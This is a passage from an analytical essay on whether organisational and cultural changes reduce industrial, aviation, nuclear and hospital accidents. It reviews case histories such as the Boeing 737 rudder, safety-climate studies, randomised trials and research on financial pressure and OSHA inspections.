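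Barkett and colleagues chose their cases because investigators had documented them unusually well, and they acknowledge that the cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found similar patterns in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. These patterns may be a common cause of accidents, but researchers may also be able to find them in almost any organisation, including those that never have a disaster.

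Knowing the outcome also affects how people judge an organisation. In Chemical Processing's *Get To The Root Of Accidents*, Leveson and the safety researcher Sidney Dekker describe a chemical tank that overflowed. The operator's display showed a closed valve and no flow, and the high-level alarm was silent because it had been broken for months, yet investigators thought he should have realised that the tank was filling. Staff took 31 minutes to respond to another alarm, which went off about once a month and had never before signalled a real emergency.

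Leveson and Dekker think a company that replaces a bad valve without asking how its design passed review is playing "whack-a-mole", because the same weak review will let other bad designs through. That is plausible, but testing it would require counting how many bad designs get through before and after a company improves its reviews.

Hindsight is less likely to distort evidence recorded before an accident. An independent team warned in 1999 that NASA should not treat the Shuttle as a routine operational vehicle, and Boeing's own audits had identified problems with removing parts. Auditors had warned managers at Bhopal too. These warnings make it harder to dismiss the organisational explanations as stories invented afterwards. But the evidence doesn't show how many organisations received similar warnings, did little and had no accident.

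### The 737's rudder

A specific repair seems to have ended an earlier series of Boeing 737 accidents. In March 1991 a United Airlines 737 rolled over and crashed near Colorado Springs, killing all 25 people aboard. The NTSB could not at first determine why. In September 1994 a USAir 737 crashed near Pittsburgh in a similar way, killing 132. In June 1996 the pilots of an Eastwind Airlines 737 briefly lost control near Richmond, Virginia, but landed safely.

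Investigators got new evidence from the surviving aircraft and crew. They concluded that a valve controlling the rudder, the movable surface on the tail that turns the nose left or right, could jam in a way that moved the rudder opposite to the pilots' command. A pilot who pressed harder on the pedal to correct the turn would then make it worse. The valve had two sliding parts, one inside the other, so that one could take over if the other jammed. Its designers had not foreseen that a jam could also reverse the rudder.

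Boeing redesigned the 737's rudder valve, and pilots learned a procedure for a jammed rudder. The FAA later ordered a more thorough redesign of the rudder controls and gave airlines until 2008 to install it. In published reports, investigators do not appear to have attributed any later 737 crash to the same rudder reversal.

Two events complicate the record. A SilkAir 737 crashed in Indonesia in December 1997, before the full redesign. The NTSB thought a pilot had probably crashed it deliberately, Indonesian investigators reached no conclusion, and an American jury later blamed the valve. In February 2024 the rudder pedals of a United 737 MAX stuck after it landed at Newark, but the NTSB was concerned about a different part, in which moisture could freeze.

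Success stories are subject to selection too. The three events happened within about five years, but the 737 had been in service since 1968, so the rate over its whole time in service was much lower. At three events in 28 years, there would be about a 15 per cent chance of none in the 18 years from 2008 to 2026, even without a repair. But the fleet has grown greatly, and if it flew three times as much each year after 2008, that chance would fall below 1 per cent. Together with the mechanical explanation, this makes it very likely that the repair worked.

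The new rudder controls also stayed in place when Boeing's management, staffing and production plans changed, much as the redesigned booster joint outlasted NASA's reforms. This durability is an advantage of changing equipment. But neither repair protected against other faults, such as those involving MCAS or loose foam.

Whether the rudder repair counts as a success depends partly on the period considered. If the period ends in 2008, the repair fixed a dangerous valve. If it extends to 2024, the valve, the software and the missing bolts could suggest that the company kept fixing parts of the same aircraft without fixing its own organisation. Supporting that interpretation would require evidence that the three faults had a common cause, which their occurrence in one family of aircraft does not establish.

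## Does changing safety culture reduce accidents?

NASA and Boeing both tried to change how their people worked, but two cases are too few to show how much such efforts usually achieve. Factories, building sites and hospitals provide better evidence because researchers can compare many teams there. These researchers rarely measure culture directly, and most rely on surveys of safety climate.

### Surveys and injuries

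A typical survey asks workers whether their supervisor "insists we wear our protective equipment even if it is uncomfortable".

*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) combined many earlier studies. Across 421 work groups, the correlation between a group's safety climate and its accidents and injuries was −0.39. If both measures followed a bell curve, about 63 per cent of groups with a worse than average climate would have more injuries than average, compared with 37 per cent of groups with a better than average climate.

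For individual workers, the correlation was only −0.14. One person's low score may reflect a recent quarrel with a supervisor, and averaging a team's answers removes some of this noise. The link between climate and injuries probably does not come from unhappy workers exaggerating both their injuries and their managers' faults, because among groups it was stronger when the injuries came from official or medical records than when workers reported their own.

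It is harder to tell whether a poor safety climate leads to injuries or injuries lead to a poor safety climate. Many of these studies compared a climate survey with injuries from before the survey. In *Safety Climate and Injuries*, Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010) analysed these separately from studies that counted injuries after the survey. Climate predicted later injuries with a correlation of −0.24, while injuries predicted later climate slightly better, at −0.29. Workers who have just seen a colleague injured may well give the company a lower score. Each correlation rests on about ten samples, so the gap between them is too small to show which effect is stronger.

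The danger of the work could also produce a correlation between safety climate and injuries. Roofers fall more often than office clerks, however good their managers are. Beus and colleagues had four specialists check 29 climate surveys for questions that did not belong. Half of the surveys with such questions asked how risky the job was, which would make climate look more closely related to injuries than it is.

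Unreported injuries could bias the results in the other direction. A US government audit suggested that as many as two-thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses go unreported, partly because workers fear punishment. If a better safety climate encourages people to report injuries, a company's recorded injuries could rise even as fewer injuries occur.

Workers' view of management's commitment to safety predicted later injuries more consistently than any other topic in the surveys. Safety climate predicted injuries less well when researchers counted them over a longer period. Beus and colleagues suggest that the climate may change in that time, or that something else, such as new machinery, may intervene.

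### Nuclear plants

Injuries such as cuts and falls may be a poor guide to the risk of a major accident. Nuclear plants also record events that involve the reactor more directly, such as unplanned emergency shutdowns. A survey on safety culture in the summer of 2010 drew responses from 2,876 people at 63 American nuclear sites, nearly all of those then operating. Researchers compared each site's average score with 11 measures of its performance in 2010 and 2011.

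Sites with higher safety culture scores did significantly better in 13 of the 22 comparisons. The correlation between these scores and emergency shutdowns was −0.37 in 2010 and −0.27 in 2011. Their correlation with the rate of workplace accidents was close to zero in 2010 and weak enough to be due to chance in 2011.

Some of the other measures overlap with culture. For example, one counted the problems that government inspectors had traced to how a site found and fixed its faults. Shutdowns are a more independent test, but their correlations with individual survey topics were unstable. Staff ratings of their training had the strongest correlation with shutdowns in 2010 (−0.46) but almost none a year later (−0.09). The survey's nine topics produced 198 comparisons, and about ten would look significant by chance alone.

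Miller, Hammond and colleagues (2019) cite this survey and the two reviews of injuries as evidence that safety performance improves as culture improves. But a difference between two sites does not show that changing the culture at one of them would make it safer. A well-funded plant might have both contented staff and new pumps, and the pumps may be why it has fewer accidents. A campaign to raise survey scores at a neighbouring plant would then leave the cause of its accidents in place.

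### Coaching supervisors

The psychologist Dov Zohar tested whether changing what supervisors say to their teams makes work safer. *Modifying supervisory practices to improve subunit safety* (Zohar, 2002) describes the first trial. Interviewers asked maintenance workers about recent conversations with their supervisors. Each supervisor received weekly feedback on how often safety had come up, and their managers saw the same figures. The supervisors began to talk about safety more often. Their teams had fewer minor injuries, and more workers wore ear protection.

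*The Use of Supervisory Practices as Leverage to Improve Safety Behavior* (Zohar and Luria, 2003) presents three studies of this kind. *Managerial support and feedback consequences on behavioral safety maintenance* reports that the results in an oil refinery and two food factories were similar to those of the first trial.

A later trial used random assignment. Zohar and Polachek (2014) worked with 26 teams, 364 workers in all, at a company that built sections of large metal structures. They randomly chose 13 supervisors to receive feedback, though they moved one who refused to the comparison group and replaced him. The method was cheap:

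1. Students telephoned workers at random times and asked what their supervisor had seemed to care about when they last spoke: safety, speed or teamwork.
2. Each chosen supervisor saw his team's average ratings in a private meeting of 30 to 45 minutes and set himself a target for each.
3. Six weeks later, after more telephone calls, he had a second meeting.

On a scale from 1 to 3, workers' ratings of how much these supervisors stressed safety rose from 1.84 to 2.78, while the ratings for speed fell from 2.27 to 1.41. Ratings in the comparison group changed little. Two outside consultants, who did not know which teams' supervisors had received feedback, rated each team's protection against hazards such as fire and falling objects. The average score rose from 6.0 to 7.8 out of 10 for the feedback teams and fell from 6.2 to 6.1 for the others.

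This is good evidence that a company can deliberately change a team's climate, and that working conditions can improve as a result. But Zohar and Polachek did not measure injuries, and they did their last audits only six to eight weeks after the programme ended. They had planned to return after a year, but the company changed owners. Rasmussen expected safety campaigns to work only while they continued, and this trial was too short to test that.

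They also did not measure output, so it is unclear whether the pressure from supervisors had increased it. If the teams produced less once their supervisors stopped pressing for speed, managers might soon have told the supervisors to start again.

Peter Kines and colleagues (2010) tried a similar method on Danish building sites, giving foremen coaching and feedback every two weeks. They followed five gangs for up to 42 weeks and made more than 22,000 observations of whether things such as railings and walkways were safe. Safety improved by 7 per cent in one coached gang and 12 per cent in the other, but not significantly in the three comparison gangs. Workers' views of the safety climate improved in only one coached gang, and on only one of seven topics. The many observations came from only five gangs, so a good foreman or an easy phase of construction could explain much of the result.

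A randomised trial on eight American building sites gave workers feedback on hazards and rewarded whole sites for safe conditions. Safety climate scores improved slightly compared with control sites over about five months. Bronkhorst, Tummers and Steijn (2018) note in *Improving safety climate and behavior through a multifaceted intervention* that researchers have tried to change safety climate in only a handful of studies, mostly by working with supervisors. Their own experiment in health care involved several levels of the organisation, and both climate and behaviour improved.

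### Training hospital teams

Hospitals have adopted crew resource management, a form of training from aviation. It teaches people to brief each other before a task, speak up about problems and listen when a junior colleague does. A 2006 review by Eduardo Salas and colleagues found that trainees usually liked the training and often changed their behaviour, but its effect on safety was unclear.

The most encouraging hospital results come from the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for American military veterans. Surgical teams attended a day of training, introduced briefings before operations and debriefings afterwards, and received a year of coaching. Julia Neily and colleagues (2010) compared 74 hospitals that had done this with 34 that had not yet started. Deaths fell by 18 per cent in the trained hospitals and by 7 per cent in the others. Each additional three months of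 the programme was associated with about one fewer death per 2,000 operations.

However, the hospitals were not randomly assigned to the training, and those that received it started with more deaths, 17 per 1,000 operations against 15 in the others. Both groups ended at 14. The training may have closed the gap, but hospitals also tend to improve without help after an unusually bad year. Hospitals that took part for longer improved more, which makes it more likely that the training had some effect.

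A randomised trial on maternity wards was less encouraging. Peter Nielsen and colleagues (2007) trained 1,307 staff at seven American hospitals and compared those hospitals with eight others, over 28,536 deliveries. Afterwards, something went wrong for the mother or baby in 8.3 per cent of deliveries at the trained hospitals and 7.2 per cent at the others. Trained teams started emergency caesareans sooner, 21 minutes after the decision instead of 33. With only 15 hospitals, the results were compatible with anything from a reduction in harm of 3 percentage points to an increase of more than 5, so the trial could have missed a worthwhile benefit.

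The Safer Patients Initiative in Britain tried to change whole hospitals by combining specific improvements in care with training for senior leaders, who were supposed to make safety a priority throughout. Amirta Benning and colleagues (2011) evaluated both phases. In the first, they compared four participating hospitals with 18 others. Staff at the participating hospitals gave better answers on only one of 11 topics, organisational climate, and by only 0.08 points on a 5-point scale. Senior managers were enthusiastic, but the programme had barely reached the medical wards.

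The second evaluation compared nine participating English hospitals with nine similar ones. Care improved in both groups, and the researchers detected little additional effect from the programme. Other national efforts to improve safety were under way at the same time, so the comparison hospitals were probably making many of the same changes. If the researchers had studied only the participating hospitals, they could easily have credited the programme with the whole improvement.

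### Michigan and England

In 2004, intensive-care units in Michigan began a programme to prevent bloodstream infections from catheters, the tubes that doctors insert into large veins. It became one of the best-known successes in patient safety. Part of it was technical. Doctors had to follow five steps:

- wash their hands
- clean the patient's skin with chlorhexidine
- use full sterile coverings
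- avoid the groin where possible
- remove catheters that patients no longer needed

A checklist and a cart stocked with the right supplies made this easier. These measures are event-specific because they block the main pathways to one kind of infection.

The cultural part was broader. Staff learned how accidents happen, looked for hazards on their own unit and worked with a senior hospital executive to remove them. Nurses could stop a doctor who skipped a step, except in an emergency. Each unit received regular reports of its infection rate.

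Jill Marsteller and colleagues then tested the approach in a randomised trial of 45 American units, half of which started about seven months after the rest. England later ran a similar national programme called Matching Michigan.

| Programme | Infections per 1,000 catheter-days, before | Infections per 1,000 catheter-days, after |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 103 units | 7.7 | 1.4 |
| England, about 200 adult units | 3.7 | 1.5 |
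| Randomised trial, units that started first | 4.5 | 1.3 |
| Randomised trial, units still waiting | 2.7 | 2.2 |

The Michigan study, which Peter Pronovost and colleagues published in 2006, had no comparison group. In England, units joined in stages, so Julian Bion and colleagues (2013) could track infections before and after the training. Infections were already falling before it and did not fall faster afterwards. England had run several earlier campaigns against hospital infections, so many units may already have adopted the technical steps. Mary Dixon-Woods and colleagues, who observed English units during the programme, found that some staff saw it as yet another instruction from the government. Michigan's hospitals had joined voluntarily and compared their results with each other.

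The randomised trial makes it likely that the programme itself can prevent infections. The units that started first had more infections to begin with, which exaggerates their improvement, but the difference remained large after the researchers adjusted for this.

None of these studies shows how much the cultural part contributed, because every unit received both parts. A separate Michigan programme for surgery also combined a checklist with the cultural work. Bradley Reames and colleagues (2015) compared 14 participating hospitals with 15 others and found no extra reduction in infections, complications or deaths. Surgical infections have more varied causes than catheter infections, and no list of five steps deals with most of them. Perhaps better teamwork helps most when the team already knows which steps prevent the harm. If so, the cultural work in the Michigan catheter programme was partly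 a way of getting people to use an event-specific measure properly.

Michigan also provides some of the best evidence that such an improvement can last. After three years, the 90 units still taking part had a rate of 1.1 infections per 1,000 catheter-days. But these units were still receiving reports of their infections, and the ones that had dropped out may have done worse.

### Research since 2024

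Recent work has added more surveys and reviews than trials. In *Association between the safety climate and occupational injury* (2024), Min, Jang and colleagues surveyed Korean workers, but they measured climate and injuries at the same time, so their survey cannot show which came first. *Systematic Review of Workplace Interventions to Support Young Workers’ Safety* (2024) cites a study by Ajslev and colleagues in which workers who reported more problems with their safety climate were more likely to report an accident two years later. The review found only three studies of measures to improve young workers' safety, and each tested something different, so the evidence was insufficient to say what works.

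In health care, reviews often count any improvement in treatment as a matter of safety culture. *Integrating Safety Culture and Quality Improvement in Paediatric Emergency Departments* (2025) includes a Turkish hospital that trained its doctors to treat croup, a childhood breathing illness, and sent them reminders. The share of children who had X-rays fell from 37 to 17 per cent, and the number who came back did not change. Care improved, but this is little evidence that the hospital would handle an unfamiliar danger better.

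*Enhancing Safety Culture for Formal Caregivers in Long-Term Care* (2025) recommends acting on several parts of an organisation at once, since staff, procedures and management affect each other. The advice is sensible, but making several changes at once makes it harder to find out which one worked. In a review for the US nuclear regulator, the government laboratory PNNL asked for more research on how organisations create and maintain a safety culture.

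### Why disasters are different

Almost all of these trials measured frequent events, such as infections and minor injuries, or behaviour that might prevent them. Disasters are too rare for the same kind of trial. Suppose a culture programme halved the rate of core melts from its historical average of one per 5,000 reactor-years. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this, researchers would need to wait for about 68 core melts, 45 at reactors without the programme and 23 at reactors with it. With the roughly 400 reactors now operating, that would take more than a thousand years.

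Researchers could measure injuries instead of disasters if the same changes reduced both, but the two often have different causes. Requiring gloves prevents cuts but doesn't stop workers from overfilling a tank. In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. An independent panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker concluded that BP had mistaken a falling injury rate for a sign that its processes were under control. In 2010 the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded and killed 11 people. Executives were aboard that day partly to praise the crew for seven years without a serious injury.

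A programme that reduces injuries could make a disaster more likely if it draws attention and money away from maintenance, or less likely if people who report a loose handrail also report a faulty alarm. The nuclear survey slightly supports the second possibility, since culture scores were related to shutdowns. Shutdowns are not accidents, though, and usually mean that the reactor responded to a problem as designed.

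The most useful trials would measure the condition of barriers against major accidents. Researchers could randomly assign plants to a programme and count overdue safety repairs, disabled alarms and the hours in which several barriers were out of action together. These problems occur often enough to measure. Zohar and Polachek's audits came closest, but before the trial the researchers removed from the audit list every hazard that depended on senior managers. The audits could not have detected a better decision about something like the refrigeration at Bhopal.

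### Is "culture" just another word for the accident?

The term "safety culture" became popular after an international group of nuclear experts used it in 1986 to explain the Chernobyl accident. Critics have complained ever since that the term is vague. An investigator can give a circular explanation by blaming an accident on poor culture and then citing the accident as proof that the culture was poor.

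Researchers do not agree on what to measure either. The surveys that Beus and colleagues examined had between 3 and 69 questions, and studies divided safety climate into between 1 and 12 topics. Two companies could therefore both report a good safety climate and mean different things by it.

Safety culture surveys done before an accident avoid the circularity, and they predict later injuries to some extent. Surveys are harder to use after an accident, as the NTSB found at Boeing.

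Vagueness is a bigger problem for managers who want to know what to do. "Improve the culture" could mean almost anything, whereas a hospital can introduce, check and test a rule that lets nurses stop a doctor who skips a step. The successful programmes all consisted of specific changes like this, so it is unclear what the word "culture" adds. Calling the change cultural could add a prediction that it will spread, so that a nurse who has stopped one doctor over a catheter will also question a wrong dose, but few of these studies looked for improvements outside their target.

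### Safety paperwork

Some safety programmes produce a lot of paperwork without changing how the work is done. In *Safety Work versus the Safety of Work* (2019), Drew Rae and David Provan distinguish safety work, which is what organisations do in the name of safety, such as audits, meetings, forms and slogans, from the safety of work, which is whether people get hurt doing their jobs. Organisations have reasons to do safety work even when it does not prevent injuries. It shows regulators and customers that they take safety seriously, and it reassures their own managers.

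Rae, Provan and colleagues call safety work that contributes nothing to safe operation "clutter". Suppose an electrician has to fill in a four-page risk assessment before replacing a light fitting. He has done the job hundreds of times, so he copies last week's form. This takes 20 minutes and doesn't change how he works. Clutter tends to accumulate because managers risk blame for the next accident if they abolish a form, but rarely if they add one.

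Sidney Dekker makes a related criticism in *The Bureaucratization of Safety* (2014). When an organisation judges its managers by the number of recorded injuries, they have a reason to reclassify injuries or discourage reporting. The organisation may then look safer while it learns less about its hazards. This is relevant to the fourth premise, that organisational change does not create new risks of comparable size. A culture programme can take staff away from useful work and give managers false confidence.

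But paperwork sometimes matters, as it did when Boeing had no record of the door plug's removal. One way to tell useful paperwork from useless paperwork is to ask whether anyone would act differently if the answer on the form changed. An inspector who saw a record of the removal would have looked for the bolts, while nobody would act differently after reading the electrician's form.

The critics have many examples, but it is hard to estimate how much safety work is clutter, and removing a form also needs testing. Their criticism fits the Safer Patients Initiative, which had enthusiastic leaders but little effect on the wards, better than it fits Zohar's trials, in which supervisors filled in no forms.

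### Who reports to whom

The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins thinks companies pay too much attention to attitudes. In *Organising for Safety* (2019), he argues that culture follows from structure, meaning who has authority over whom and what each person is accountable for. If a refinery's safety engineers report to a site manager whose main task is to cut costs, they will find it hard to stop production, whatever they believe about safety. Hopkins would have them report to a senior engineer at headquarters, who does not depend on the site's profits.

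Before the Texas City explosion, BP had left much of the responsibility for safety to its individual sites. After Deepwater Horizon, it created a central safety department with its own staff in the operating businesses and the power to intervene. This resembles the central authority that the Rogers Commission recommended for NASA.

An organisation's structure is easier to check than its attitudes. An outsider can quickly find out whom a safety engineer reports to, whereas a company can coach its staff before an attitude survey. Zohar's trials are partly consistent with a focus on structure. He changed the information that supervisors received, rather than trying to persuade workers to value safety, and the workers' survey answers then improved.

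However, Hopkins relies mainly on case studies of disasters, which have the same selection problem as the histories of NASA and Boeing. Managers can also reverse a reorganisation, and a central department may know too little about each site to notice when something is wrong. If Hopkins is right, there is still a case for changing organisations, but companies should spend less on campaigns and more on reporting lines.

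### High-reliability organisations

In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts at the University of California, Berkeley, looked for organisations that did dangerous work with very few accidents. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant, and called them high-reliability organisations. The researchers wanted to know how people prevented accidents, which Perrow had argued were inevitable in some systems.

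On an aircraft carrier, the navy's strict hierarchy relaxed when flying became busy, and decisions passed to whoever knew most about the problem. Even the most junior sailor could stop a landing. In one well-known incident, a sailor reported that he had lost a tool on the deck, where an engine might have sucked it in. The crew sent the ship's aircraft to land elsewhere until they found the tool, and the next day his commander praised him in front of the crew.

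Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later summarised the findings as five habits. People in these organisations look for small failures, distrust simple explanations, pay attention to front-line work, prepare to recover from surprises and let the person with the most expertise decide. All five could help prevent accidents whose pathways nobody has listed, so the theory appeals to people who favour systemic measures.

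The evidence that changing safety culture reduces accidents is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. Researchers chose organisations with good safety records and described their habits. To show that these habits prevented accidents, they would also have needed to study similar organisations with bad records and find the habits missing. A good record can also mislead. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan found a long series of near-accidents in the American military's handling of nuclear weapons, despite its record of no accidental nuclear explosion.

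Leveson and her colleagues object that the organisations in the Berkeley studies had unusual advantages. Their technology was stable and well understood. Navies had been landing aircraft on ships for decades, and a crew could practise the same landing thousands of times and learn from small mistakes. The aircraft carriers were also mostly training in peacetime, when a captain could halt flights if conditions became dangerous. A company with customers waiting has less freedom to stop work. In air traffic control, some of the credit for safety belongs to the engineers who designed the system to be loosely coupled.

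Leveson also distinguishes reliability from safety. A part or a person can do the same thing correctly every time and still contribute to an accident. The misleading lamp in the Air Force relief system was reliable in this sense, and a crew that followed their instructions exactly would have trusted the lamp. Well-drilled teams carry out a sound procedure well, but someone still has to discover when a procedure is wrong.

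The five habits can still be useful elsewhere. Any organisation, including one whose technology is new, benefits when people can admit mistakes without fear of punishment, as a sailor can after losing a tool. But an organisation with new technology cannot rehearse a process it does not yet understand, and its staff may not know which small failures are warnings. It could copy the carrier's rules about speaking up within a few months, but carrier crews needed decades of practice to learn what to speak up about.

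## Do incentives and outside oversight reduce accidents?

Unlike an aircraft carrier, most companies that do dangerous work have shareholders and creditors. Economists have tested whether pressure from them leads to more injuries, and whether government inspectors reduce injuries. These studies cover thousands of workplaces, many more than the trials of safety culture.

### Pressure to meet a forecast

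A company's share price can drop sharply if it earns slightly less than analysts forecast. eBay's fell 22 per cent when the company missed a forecast for the end of 2004 by one cent a share. Managers who expect to narrowly miss a forecast may ask people to work faster, or put off training until the results are out.

*Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) compared American companies that met or just beat earnings forecasts with companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. Companies that just reach a forecast are more likely to have strained to do it. If injuries depended only on how well a company was doing, these companies should have had more injuries than one of the other groups and fewer than the other, but they had more than either.

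The data came from OSHA, the US regulator of workplace safety. The sample covered 35,350 annual records from workplaces belonging to 868 companies, according to MEC&F Expert Engineers' *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017). OHS Insider's *New study finds efforts to meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety* reports that about one worker in 24 had an injury or illness in companies that just reached the earnings forecast, compared with one in 27 elsewhere, a difference of about 12 per cent. After the researchers allowed for other differences between companies, the gap was between 5 and 15 per cent.

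*Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), Caskey and Ozel's summary of their own research, links the extra injuries to higher output per worker and to cuts in spending that managers can postpone. The pattern was weaker in highly unionised industries and in companies with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. It was also weaker in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation. This suggests that outsiders can offset some of the pressure to meet earnings expectations. But employers who pay more for each injury also have more reason to hide injuries, so the weaker pattern in those states may partly reflect unreported injuries.

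### Debt, cash and high prices

In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) studied 25,380 American workplaces owned by 2,251 companies between 2002 and 2009. When a company's debt rose by about 22 per cent of its assets, injuries at its workplaces were 5.6 per cent higher the next year. At a factory with 1,000 workers and an average injury rate, that would mean about two more injuries a year. Injuries were unrelated to a company's later debt, which makes it less likely that accidents caused the debt.

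Companies that borrow heavily may differ in other ways, for instance by using more heavy machinery. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore looked for events that changed how much cash companies had for reasons unrelated to safety:

- In 2004 Congress let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25 per cent instead of 35 per cent, which gave some of them a windfall.
- In 2007 and 2008 lenders became reluctant to lend, which hurt companies whose debts happened to fall due.
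- Between 2002 and 2008 the price of oil rose from about $25 to over $130 a barrel, so oil producers had more money to spend on their other businesses.

The study compared the change in injuries at workplaces affected by each event with the change at similar unaffected workplaces (difference-in-differences). Injuries generally fell when companies gained cash and rose when they lost it, especially in companies with a lot of debt. The estimates imply that increasing cash flow by one standard deviation, a fairly ordinary swing, would reduce injuries by about 8 to 12 per cent. The oil comparison included only 19 producers, but a hidden difference between companies could explain the results only if it produced the same pattern in three unrelated events.

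This is better evidence than accident histories that one organisational condition affects many pathways, because the researchers did not choose companies that had already had a disaster. However, the effects are modest, at about half the 20 per cent reduction that the simple model assumed for a systemic measure, and companies usually cannot arrange a windfall for themselves. The effects also concern mostly ordinary injuries rather than disasters, though Cohn and Wardlaw cite two earlier studies which found that airlines with lower profit margins were more likely to have serious accidents.

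The effect of extra money on safety can depend on where the money comes from. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2025) studied American metal mines, none of which controls world metal prices. When the price of a mine's metal rose, the mine earned more, but injuries and safety violations increased substantially. Each hour spent on safety now meant giving up more valuable production. When mines received extra cash without a higher price for their output, injuries fell. Booms can therefore be dangerous as well as slumps, and a bigger safety budget may not help much if managers are also in more of a hurry.

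Outsiders with a financial interest in a company can make its workplaces more or less safe. Lenders gain power over a company when it breaks the terms of a loan, and *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that the resulting pressure to cut costs made workplaces less safe. But *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports fewer injuries at companies that more analysts follow, with a stronger effect for analysts based nearby. It attributes this to analysts monitoring how managers run the company. Although analysts' forecasts put managers under pressure, this monitoring may deter managers from neglecting safety. Another possible explanation is that well-run companies attract more analysts.

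### Nuclear plants that had to compete

In the late 1990s and early 2000s, many American states deregulated their electricity markets, and about half of the country's nuclear reactors passed to companies that sold power at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared these reactors with those that stayed under price regulation, before and after the sales. Safety seemed to improve more at the reactors that had to compete. They had fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, and their workers were exposed to less radiation. They also generated considerably more electricity.

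Hausman suggests that the profit motive explains this. A nuclear plant is expensive to build but cheap to run, so its owner loses a lot of money whenever it stops. Regulated utilities could pass many of their costs on to customers, which gave them less reason to prevent breakdowns. But the same motive could make an operator reluctant to shut down a reactor as a precaution, and her explanation depends on a regulator strong enough to close an unsafe plant. She also warns that the result may not hold for a plant near permanent closure, whose owner has few future profits to protect. The struggling plant at Bhopal was in a similar position.

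Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered problems in the data and methods, and found much smaller effects on emergency shutdowns. With 2008 and 2009 excluded, the effect could not be distinguished from chance. Hausman's *Comment* (2019) responds to their criticisms. The improvement in safety is therefore doubtful, but Lei and Tsai did not report that competition made the plants more dangerous. None of this work measures the risk of a core melt. The law limits how much an owner must pay after a catastrophe, so profit gives owners too little reason to prevent one.

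### Inspections by lottery

Regulators sometimes choose workplaces for inspection at random, which lets researchers separate the effect of an inspection from the reasons for it. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces in California with 409 similar uninspected ones. Injuries fell by about 9 per cent after an inspection, and the cost of injury claims fell by 26 per cent. The researchers found no effect on sales, jobs or the chance of a firm closing.

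The study was not quite a randomised trial because, as the Department of Labor's *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* explains, the researchers did not know which other workplaces had been in the draw for inspection. They had to pick comparisons from the same industry and region. Injuries in the two groups had been following similar trends beforehand, and the department rates the evidence as moderate. The cost of claims fell by more than their number, which suggests that inspected firms had not just started hiding injuries, since minor injuries are usually easier to hide than expensive ones.

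The same researchers later studied 13,251 of the most hazardous American workplaces, for which they knew the result of each inspection lottery. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* reports that workplaces chosen for inspection had 3 per cent fewer serious injuries over about four years. For those actually inspected, the reduction was 4 per cent, or 0.8 injuries per inspection. If inspections had no effect, chance would produce a difference this large about 7 per cent of the time, so the result is suggestive but not conclusive. Inspectors visited about a quarter of the comparison workplaces within the next three years, which would make the effect look smaller.

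An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, so the agency would have paid roughly $4,250 for each serious injury prevented. This excludes employers' spending on improvements, but the cost is low enough that even a 4 per cent reduction could be worthwhile.

Mendeloff and Gray (2005), in *Inside the Black Box*, asked how inspections prevent injuries. If employers correct only the violations an inspector cites, only the injuries those violations cause should become rarer. If a fine makes employers obey safety rules in general, every kind of injury the rules cover should become rarer. If it makes managers pay more attention to safety as a whole, even injuries that no rule covers should become rarer.

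One study used injury records from American factories for 1992 to 1998. At factories with fewer than 250 workers, inspections that led to a fine had their largest effect on injuries from exertion, such as straining a back while lifting. These injuries made up about half of the serious injuries in the full sample, and OSHA had no rules about them. Citations also had some specific effects. When inspectors cited a factory for missing protective equipment, the injuries that such equipment prevents became less common.

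An inspection can therefore be both event-specific and systemic. An inspector who makes a company fit a guard to one machine may also prompt its managers to look at how workers lift boxes. This is some of the best evidence that attention to safety spreads to hazards nobody has listed for correction. It is not conclusive, because employers can more easily leave a strained back out of their records than a crushed hand. However, OSHA inspectors can demand a company's injury log, which gives employers a reason to keep it more carefully after a visit.

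The effect may not extend to large industrial plants. Mendeloff and Gray found no benefit from inspections at factories with more than 250 workers, and most refineries and nuclear plants employ more than that. The benefit also shrank over time. Gray and Mendeloff (2004), in *The Declining Effects of OSHA Inspections on Manufacturing Injuries*, estimated that an inspection with a fine reduced injuries by about 15 per cent in the early 1980s, 8 per cent around 1990 and 1 per cent between 1992 and 1998. They could not explain the decline.

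A research review summarised in ISHN's *Study* (2015) found strong evidence that actual citations and fines reduce injuries, but limited and mixed evidence that the mere possibility of an inspection does.

### Laws that make companies manage their own risks

Inspectors who work from a rulebook can enforce only the rules already in it. Rasmussen thought that detailed rules set from above could work in a stable industry, but not where technology changes much faster than legislation. Some governments have therefore passed laws that require a company to identify its own hazards and show how it controls them.

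The best-known example is the safety case, which Britain made compulsory for offshore oil and gas installations after the Piper Alpha fire. It works in four steps:

1. The operator identifies the major accidents that could happen on its installation.
2. It explains how it will prevent each one and limit the harm.
3. It argues that any further reduction in risk would cost far more than it was worth.
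4. The regulator reads the case and decides whether to accept it. Without acceptance, the installation may not operate.

Under a safety case, the company has to show that its installation is safe, whereas the engineers before the Challenger launch were expected to show that launching was unsafe. A safety case also requires the people who know the installation best to think about its hazards, and it can cover new equipment without a new law.

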